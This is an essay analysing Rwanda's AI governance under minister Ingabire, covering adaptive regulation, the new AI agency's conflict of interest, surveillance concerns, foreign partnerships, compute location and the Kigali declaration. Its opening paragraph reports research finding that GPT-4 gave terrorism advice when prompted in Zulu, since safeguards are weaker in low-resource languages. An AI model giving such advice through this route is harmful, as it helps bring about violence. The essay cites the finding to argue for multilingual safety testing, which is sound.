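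Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025), in *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, report that large language models tend to make more false claims in African languages than in English. Users can also get past the models' safeguards more easily in languages with little training data, and researchers recorded OpenAI's GPT-4 giving advice on terrorism when prompted in Zulu. The farm regulator would have no particular reason to ask dangerous questions in Kinyarwanda, so a farm service built on such a model might pass every test of its farming advice and still answer them.

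Ingabire could reply that a small country cannot supervise the world's largest AI companies and should assign its few experts to the places where Rwandans use the technology. This is a strong argument. Segun and colleagues write that Africa hosts less than 1% of the world's supercomputers, which makes it hard for African groups to run complex tests on frontier models. Rwanda could still add a check on the underlying model to her rules for each use by requiring suppliers to show the model's safety results, including results in Kinyarwanda, before a ministry buys the service.

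African researchers have proposed sharing the larger task. Segun and colleagues found evidence of work on AI safety, accuracy or reliability in only 11 of the 41 African countries in a global index. They count Rwanda among the more active countries because its policy calls for ethical and safety precautions. Their plan has five parts:

- policy that protects the human rights of the people most exposed to harm
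- an African AI Safety Institute to test models and study regional risks
- public education about AI
- an early-warning system, with tests in at least 25 African languages
- a yearly African Union forum on AI safety and security

For a quicker start, Wiaterek and colleagues suggest that the Africa AI Council, endorsed at the Kigali summit that Ingabire's ministry co-hosted, convene existing experts at once and then set up a permanent task force. They also observe that African leaders seem to have given more attention to bias than to other AI risks, which matches Ingabire's own list. According to Segun and colleagues, the summit's declaration "mentioned little with regard to AI safety".

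A shared institute would suit adaptive regulation well. It could test a model once in Kinyarwanda and other languages, and each government could then use the results in its own rules for clinics or farms. It would cost money that governments could otherwise spend on devices or electricity, and it would depend on companies giving it access. But without it, each country would have to repeat the tests or trust the developer.

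### The National AI Agency

On 8 June 2026, Rwanda's cabinet approved a National AI Agency to accelerate AI "development, innovation, adoption, investment, and governance", according to allAfrica's *Govt to Set Up National Artificial Intelligence Agency* (2026). Making one agency responsible for both promoting and governing AI creates a conflict of interest. For example, officials whose success depends on getting a diagnostic aid adopted have a reason to overlook its faults rather than enforce the rules.

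Ingabire describes Rwanda's national AI agency mainly in terms of adoption. In The New Times' *Inside the newly approved national AI agency*, she calls it "Rwanda's central engine for AI implementation and ecosystem development". Its mandate includes ethics and safety, but preventing harm is not among the five problems she said it should solve, which are slow implementation, poor access to data, too little computing power, a shortage of talent and a lack of investment.

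Accounts differ on the legal powers of Rwanda's new AI agency. Umunota's *New AI agency approved as Rwanda deepens digital economy push* (2026) reported that the agency would both regulate and promote AI. It would then be regulating projects it also promotes. Five months later, Mugisha thought that its mandate emphasised promotion and that its power to compel anyone was unclear. That would make the conflict of interest smaller, but Rwanda may then have no AI regulator with real authority.

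The first senior appointments leave the matter open. In October, President Kagame appointed chiefs of operations, delivery, and strategy and partnerships, according to allAfrica's *National Ai Agency Gets New Leaders* (2026). None of the three titles includes safety or oversight, though other appointments may follow. The new chief of operations previously ran the government's hub for scaling up AI projects. His experience will help the agency deliver services, but he may find it hard to judge projects he helped start.

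There is a reasonable case for keeping the functions together, since Rwanda has few AI specialists and Ingabire argued at Davos that people who use a technology regulate it better. She also told The New Times that the agency would not replace the Kigali Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, which works on governance and "regulatory experimentation". But the centre has ties to her ministry, and she did not describe it as an enforcement body. iAfrica reported that the agency also takes over the work of the ministry's AI office, and that office was already meant to monitor its own work.

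A New Times editorial on allAfrica, *Rwanda's AI Agency Is Timely, but Delivery Will Matter Most* (2026), called for clear mandates and measurable goals. It wanted to see better information for farmers, more efficient healthcare, more competitive businesses and good jobs. The government could add safety goals, such as publishing every serious error. More importantly, it could let a separate body, perhaps the health regulator or the Data Protection Office, stop a project over the AI agency's objection.

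### Misuse by the state

Separating promotion from regulation would not be enough if the government itself misused AI. Segun and colleagues warn that African governments with little tolerance for opposition may use AI for surveillance. They cite activists' fears about facial recognition in Uganda and Zimbabwe, but give no Rwandan example.

Human-rights groups have accused Rwanda of other digital surveillance. In July 2021, Amnesty International said that the authorities had potentially targeted more than 3,500 activists, journalists and politicians with Pegasus, spyware that secretly takes over phones. It reported finding traces of Pegasus on the phone of Carine Kanimba, whose father, the government critic Paul Rusesabagina, was then on trial in Kigali. The foreign minister, Vincent Biruta, denied that Rwanda used Pegasus or had the technical capability to use it. Pegasus is not an AI system,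 but AI could greatly reduce the work of searching the messages and recordings that such surveillance collects.

Ingabire's main safeguard against the misuse of data is the privacy law. In New Delhi she also described a national data hub and said Rwanda did not want to "wait for a crisis" before asking who was using its data and why. She was discussing sovereignty, so she may have been thinking mainly of foreign companies. The same question applies to Rwandan ministries and security services, especially if the hub makes it easier to combine records from different offices. Her proposal to hear from communities that AI has harmed would also help, as long as people can complain about a government system without fear of the government.

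## What part does she want Africa to have in building and governing AI?

Ingabire wants African countries to build and govern AI as well as use it. She made this case most strongly at an East African Community science conference in 2026, where she said "the greatest risk is remaining consumers of AI systems built elsewhere". Her reason, Nkurunziza reported, was that systems trained on foreign data may misdiagnose patients, misread markets and misclassify crops. She had sounded more hopeful in Singapore in May 2025, where she said Africans had historically been consumers of technology but "that is changing", according to Birori's *Rwanda lauds Africa’s progress in bridging global AI gaps*.

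Malaria shows how foreign data could mislead a diagnostic system. Suppose a set of symptoms is four times as common in patients with malaria as in other patients. In a country where only 1% of feverish patients have malaria, someone with those symptoms has about a 4% chance of having it. Ingabire told a Davos panel in January 2026 that malaria makes up around 70% of the cases that community health workers handle in Rwanda (Cullinan, 2026, *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions*). At that rate, someone with the same symptoms has a 90% chance of having malaria. A system trained only on the first country's records could dismiss a very likely case in Rwanda.

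This argument supports using local data more than building AI systems locally. A foreign company could correct the error by training and testing its system on Rwandan records, and a Rwandan company would repeat it if it used imported ones. Ingabire seemed to accept this at Davos, where she said that models "need to be trained on our own data" but did not say that Rwandans had to build them from scratch.

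The evidence for her warning is strongest on language. Okolo (2025), in the Brookings Institution article *AI is not Africa's savior*, attributes models' weaker performance in African languages to gaps in language data and infrastructure. The Kinyarwanda startups Ingabire praised in Paris suggest that local work can narrow such gaps quickly. Ingabire does not seem to have cited a study of foreign systems misreading African markets or crops. A fair test would also compare an imported system with what people have now. Peter Sands of the Global Fund said at Davos that refugee camps in Chad had no radiologists, so AI was the only way to read tuberculosis scans there.

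It is less clear that being a consumer is the "greatest" risk. The moderator of her 2025 panel on AI and growth argued that the people who gain most from an invention are often those who adopt and adapt it, citing mobile banking in East Africa. Ingabire made much the same point about Rwanda's drones. Her warning is more convincing if the danger is that a country cannot check, change or replace a system its clinics depend on. Avoiding that danger is close to what people at the EAC conference called AI sovereignty, the ability to build, run and govern the systems a country or region relies on.

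### Her terms for foreign partners

In New Delhi in February 2026, Ingabire said that Rwanda would not accept an arrangement in which it buys a foreign product, lets the maker train on Rwandan data and ends up with only an application. She wants foreign companies to train Rwandans and develop systems with them, so that the skills stay in the country. At the EAC conference, she said that partnership must rest on "equity, not dependency".

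The national data hub is meant to strengthen Rwanda's data sovereignty, its control over who may store, access and use its data. As part of the groundwork, a National Data Sharing Policy sets rules for how government institutions exchange records. The ministry's newsletter, *#TechHubChronicles* (2025), puts the investment in common standards and safeguards at 10 billion Rwandan francs, or about $7 million. Ingabire said in Singapore that the policy would unlock datasets across the government and "fuel our AI ambitions".

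Good data could give Rwanda bargaining power, because companies need it to make their systems work there. But she has not said publicly whether foreign companies could train models on the hub's data, what they would owe in return, or whether they would have to delete anything when a contract ended. These details matter because a company cannot easily remove what a model has already learned.

Rwanda's recent agreements meet her terms to different degrees. The one for the Gates Foundation's AI Scaling Hub provides the most local control. Ingabire signed the memorandum at the Kigali summit in April 2025, according to African Business' *Africa forges own AI path at Kigali summit* (2025), and the Kigali Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution hosts the hub. The foundation first promised $7.5 million and later more than doubled that. Hosting the hub lets a Rwandan institution build up experience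 across many projects, though it still depends on a foreign donor to pay for them.

The government's three-year agreement with Anthropic, signed three days before the New Delhi panel, is strong on training. Anthropic says government developers will get its Claude models, its coding tool, hands-on training and usage credits. The company will also support the health ministry's work on cervical cancer, malaria and maternal deaths. The agreement includes an earlier education deal that covers 2,000 Claude licences for teachers, AI training for public servants and a learning assistant for eight African countries.

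Joint development is limited under this agreement. Rwandans can build their own applications, but the underlying model remains Anthropic's, and some of the skills they learn will be specific to its products. The Government of Rwanda speaks of "strong country ownership" in its own announcement, but neither announcement covers who will own the resulting tools, where the company will process Rwandan data, or what the service will cost once the credits run out.

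The two announcements also give different versions of Ingabire's statement. In Anthropic's version, she hopes to "advance health outcomes", while the ministry's version refers more generally to public services without mentioning health. A month earlier at Davos, she had said Rwanda was talking to Anthropic about a health intelligence platform to feed "the entire national health planning systems". Neither announcement mentions this platform. If Rwanda built it on one company's model, replacing that company would be much harder than cancelling teachers' AI licences.

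OpenAI's main project in Rwanda is Horizon 1000, a joint initiative with the Gates Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* (2026), the partners will provide $50 million in funding, technology and technical support, and aim to reach 1,000 African clinics by 2028, starting in Rwanda. That averages $50,000 per clinic, only part of it in cash. In a video statement quoted by AJMC (2026), Ingabire said the project was about using AI responsibly "to reduce the burden on health care workers". OpenAI promises to support African leaders and medical experts, but its announcement includes no specific commitment to train local developers or share ownership of the tools.

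Rwanda may not be in a strong position to insist. Adegoke (2026) points out in *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa* that the project came about a year after the United States shut down its aid agency, USAID, and a health system that has lost aid has less freedom to refuse help. But having both Anthropic and OpenAI in the country helps, because the government can compare them. It could give both companies' models the same test questions in Kinyarwanda and require each contract to leave the data, test results and application code with Rwanda. If a ministry could then change supplier without rebuilding the service, it would have much of the independence Ingabire wants, even with a foreign model.

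### Where should the computers be?

At Davos in January 2025, Ingabire shared panels with three executives who disagreed about where Africa's compute should be. Strive Masiyiwa, the Zimbabwean founder of Cassava Technologies, said that compute for Africa "will have to be in Africa" and called this non-negotiable. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, warned that the continent would fall behind if every country refused to use a data centre outside its borders. Hatem Dowidar, who runs the Emirati telecoms group e&, wanted regulators to relax data sovereignty rules so that countries with cheap energy could serve those without it. Each position suits the speaker's business. Cassava is building data centres in Africa, Microsoft sells cloud services across borders, and Dowidar described the Emirates as an ideal place for data centres.

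Smith's argument was about cost. Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 had announced a $1 billion data centre in Kenya, which he said was hard to justify for 50 million people. That is $20 per person. For Rwanda's 14 million people, a centre of the same size would cost about $71 each, or 13 times the budget of the National AI Policy in total. Smith proposed a "data zone", in which Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania, Uganda and Ethiopia would agree to share the Kenyan centre. Spread across their roughly 300 million people, the cost would fall to about $3 each. He also wanted governments to move their own services to the cloud, which would guarantee customers for companies like Microsoft.

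Ingabire favours sharing too, but she was mainly interested in what African governments could pool among themselves. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, she said that countries were working through Smart Africa on rules to let data cross borders, which would give developers more training data. She also described an East African energy pool, in which a country with spare electricity could supply a neighbour whose AI systems suddenly needed more. This would help only if one country had spare power when another needed it, and there were lines to carry it.

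On the other panel, she objected to proposals for big countries to leave their excess capacity to small ones, which she thought was the wrong conversation. She said every country should get some priority, whatever its wealth, according to Digital Watch Observatory's transcript. When the moderator asked whether Donald Trump could get in the way of planning for a digital future, she answered "I think, yes", and predicted that countries would go with any partner willing to provide the infrastructure. She met with Alibaba in December 2026, which fits that prediction.

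Masiyiwa asked for compute in Africa, so he and Dowidar disagree directly about using computers in the Gulf. His position is closer to Smith's than it sounds, because he did not ask for compute in each country, and a shared centre in Kenya would meet his demand about location. But that would not settle who controls the data. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, allows US authorities to demand data that American companies hold abroad, so Rwandan records in a Microsoft centre in Kenya could be subject to both Kenyan and American law.

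Even an African-owned centre can raise this problem. *The Promise and Challenge of AI for Africa* (Gomera, 2025) gives the example of a Rwandan financial startup that cannot reach its own customer data because the servers are in Kenya or South Africa. Gomera proposes protected "digital embassies" where data would stay under local control. A treaty that guaranteed Rwanda access to its data and kept that data under Rwandan law might achieve the same thing more cheaply.

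The positions fit together better if governments distinguish between kinds of computing. Robert F. Smith, the American investor on the inclusion panel, said that handling property records or parking tickets did not need the most advanced chips, so Rwanda could run such services at home. He treated health data separately, and the government might want to keep that at home too. Larger jobs could go to a regional centre. The biggest models could be trained wherever power and chips were cheapest, as Dowidar suggested, as long as the data contained no personal records.

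Okolo recommends federated learning, which could reduce the conflict further. Each country trains a copy of a model on its own data and sends only the changes to a central computer, which combines them. Rwanda and Kenya could improve a malaria tool together without exchanging patients' files. The changes can still reveal some information about the patients, so the method would need its own safeguards.

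Sharing is politically difficult because several countries want to be the host, and technology can't change that. Rwanda's own policy proposes studying a data centre for the whole continent. iAfrica reports that Uganda plans to host what its backers call Africa's first "AI factory", a title also claimed for Cassava's project. Hosting is expensive because data centres need so much electricity. Gomera writes that a medium-sized data centre uses as much power as 50,000 homes, and many Rwandan homes still have no electricity.

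### A global compact

Ingabire told the New Delhi panel that a global compact on AI was possible if it reflected different cultures, languages and needs. In the Digital Watch transcript, she describes shared standards that would be "non-negotiables for everyone that is building and deploying AI products", which each country would then adapt to its own problems. This is consistent with her preference for adaptive regulation, because a country could keep writing its own rules for each use above a common minimum.

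She did not name any of the standards or explain who would write them, check compliance or punish violations. She also did not say how much a country could adapt a standard before it stopped being shared. Suppose the compact required a safety test for every medical AI tool. One government might insist on a trial in its own clinics while another accepted the maker's results from abroad, and both could claim to comply. A compact could avoid this by specifying how developers test a tool and publish the results, while letting each government decide what score was good enough. Terah Lyons of JPMorgan Chase, who wanted a "global baseline" for companies that work across borders, might accept that arrangement.

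Enforcement is harder for a country of Rwanda's size. A large AI company could do without 14 million customers, but it would have more reason to listen if 50 governments refused to buy systems that didn't meet the standard. Ingabire said at Davos that African countries should "aggregate demand" and follow a single strategy. She was talking about adoption, but the same buying power could help enforce a compact without a new international court or inspectorate.

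She has already worked on a more modest kind of shared guidance, an AI playbook for small states that Rwanda and Singapore produced in 2024. She described it as a roadmap for building the foundations of an AI economy. She said in Singapore that different countries had used it for their strategies, though the press report doesn't name them. A playbook can spread useful methods without long negotiations, but it gives small states no power over the companies whose systems they buy.

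In New Delhi she also asked for more African voices and offered to host the summit, saying that it should come to Africa "sooner rather than later". *India AI Impact Summit*, from the African digital-policy group CIPESA, also describes Africans as under-represented there. Rwanda was to co-chair the summit's discussions on human capital, according to The New Times' *Rwanda, India push for AI for public good*, so it was better placed than most. *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), from Switzerland's Federal Office of Communications, confirms that the next summit will be in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Kenya will host a separate summit on military AI two months earlier, the first of that series in Africa.

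Hosting a summit would allow more Africans to take part but might not change what governments discuss. Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* argues that the Indian summit continued the move from safety and governance towards innovation, even though it took place outside the rich countries. African experts may have more influence in bodies that assess evidence. The United Nations appointed an international scientific panel on AI in February 2026. According to IDRC, a Canadian development funder, the members include three researchers from IDRC's partner labs at public universities in sub-Saharan Africa.

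### The Kigali declaration and its $60 billion

Rwanda hosted the Global AI Summit on Africa in Kigali on 3 and 4 April 2025. About 2,000 people attended, and the summit produced the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence. CADE's *The Africa Declaration on AI* lists commitments to AI education, open datasets, regional data centres, harmonised policies, an Africa AI Council and a $60 billion Africa AI Fund. Ingabire had asked for many of these at Davos three months earlier.

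The ministry's newsletter and Okolo both give the number of African countries that signed as 49. The list printed with the Global AI Summit on Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) has 52, plus the African Union and Smart Africa. It does not include the Democratic Republic of Congo or Tanzania, which both border Rwanda and belong to the East African Community. Tanzania was also one of the five countries in Brad Smith's data zone. Their absence may have ordinary explanations, but the regional pooling Ingabire wants would be much weaker without them.

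The $60 billion was a target, although the ministry called it a "pledge" and wrote that leaders had "committed" the money. Crystal Rugege, who heads the Kigali centre that co-hosted the summit, spoke of "ambitions to raise" it, according to The New Times' *What the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence means*. Even the full amount would be three-quarters of the $80 billion that Brad Smith said Microsoft was spending on AI infrastructure in a single year.

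Nine months later, News Ghana's *Africa’s US$60 Billion AI Dream Confronts Governance Reality* (2026) reported that the fund was still largely on paper, with no binding formula for contributions and no public timetable. More than 20 African countries were in debt distress or at high risk of it, so large contributions from governments looked unlikely. There seems to be no public record of money entering the fund since then. Other plans have appeared beside it:

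- The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme launched a separate AI 10 Billion Initiative in February 2026. In October, UNDP (2026) described a visit to move it "from launch to delivery".
- The EAC adopted a declaration in Kigali that commits its members to a Regional AI Technologies Fund.
- Akinwumi Adesina, a former president of the African Development Bank, proposed another $10 billion fund in November 2026, to anchor a wider $50 billion effort, according to Whitehead (2026), in *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund to Put Africa at the Front*.

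The council has made more progress than the fund. Ingabire told her Singapore audience in May 2025 that Africa had "put in place" a council, but Smart Africa did not announce the members until November. allAfrica's *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025) lists seven ministers, including Ingabire, and eight independent members, among them executives from Microsoft, Google and the Gates Foundation. The council can only make recommendations. The companies' knowledge will be useful, but the council is meant to make Africa less dependent on foreign technology, and some of its advice will come from executives of companies that sell that technology.

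Okolo, who attended the Kigali summit, called it a significant milestone but criticised its "technosolutionism", the belief that technology can solve social problems. One report handed out at a sponsored session claimed that AI was "the only way" to transform critical sectors in sub-Saharan Africa. She also thought it unrealistic to build a large language model for every African language, and suggested smaller models that can run on phones. Her main concern about the declaration was whether governments would carry it out, since there was little information about what came of the promises and funding in earlier AI declarations.

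Okolo's other criticism concerned Rwanda as host. Few representatives of European and North American development agencies attended, which she attributed to Rwanda's conflict with the DRC, and few African Union staff did either. This is one observer's explanation, but it is directly relevant to Ingabire's offer to host a global summit and her plans to share data and power with neighbours.

Ingabire does not seem to have answered Okolo directly, but she said in New Delhi that her government first asks whether AI is the best way to solve a problem, which is a partial reply. Rugege also asked delegates in Kigali to make sure they were "reporting on progress" at their next meeting. Okolo herself adds, in defence of the investment, that electricity, internet access and better schools would benefit Africans even if AI proved disappointing.

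### Geneva in July 2026

President Kagame now has Rwanda's most prominent role in global AI discussions. In July 2026, while governments met in Geneva for UN talks on AI, the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, launched an AI for Good Global Commission co-chaired by Kagame and Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce. allAfrica reported 44 founding members, including Brad Smith and the heads of Amazon and the chipmaker NVIDIA. Kagame told the summit that for AI to serve humanity, "we must get it right in Africa and everywhere else". Ingabire was in Geneva for the UN meetings, but the embassy's notice of her visit contains no statement by her on the commission.

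The commission gives Rwanda regular access to people who decide where chips and data centres go, which could help with the compute Ingabire has asked for. But it is not a route to her global compact, at least for now. "This is not a rulemaking body," Benioff said at the launch, according to KT Press' *I Thought I Needed a Break*. "This is a conversation." Kagame cited the Broadband Commission, which he had co-chaired for 15 years, as proof that such bodies can deliver results. But that commission promoted internet access, which governments and telecoms companies both wanted, while non-negotiable standards would sometimes require the companies on the new commission to accept limits they don't want.
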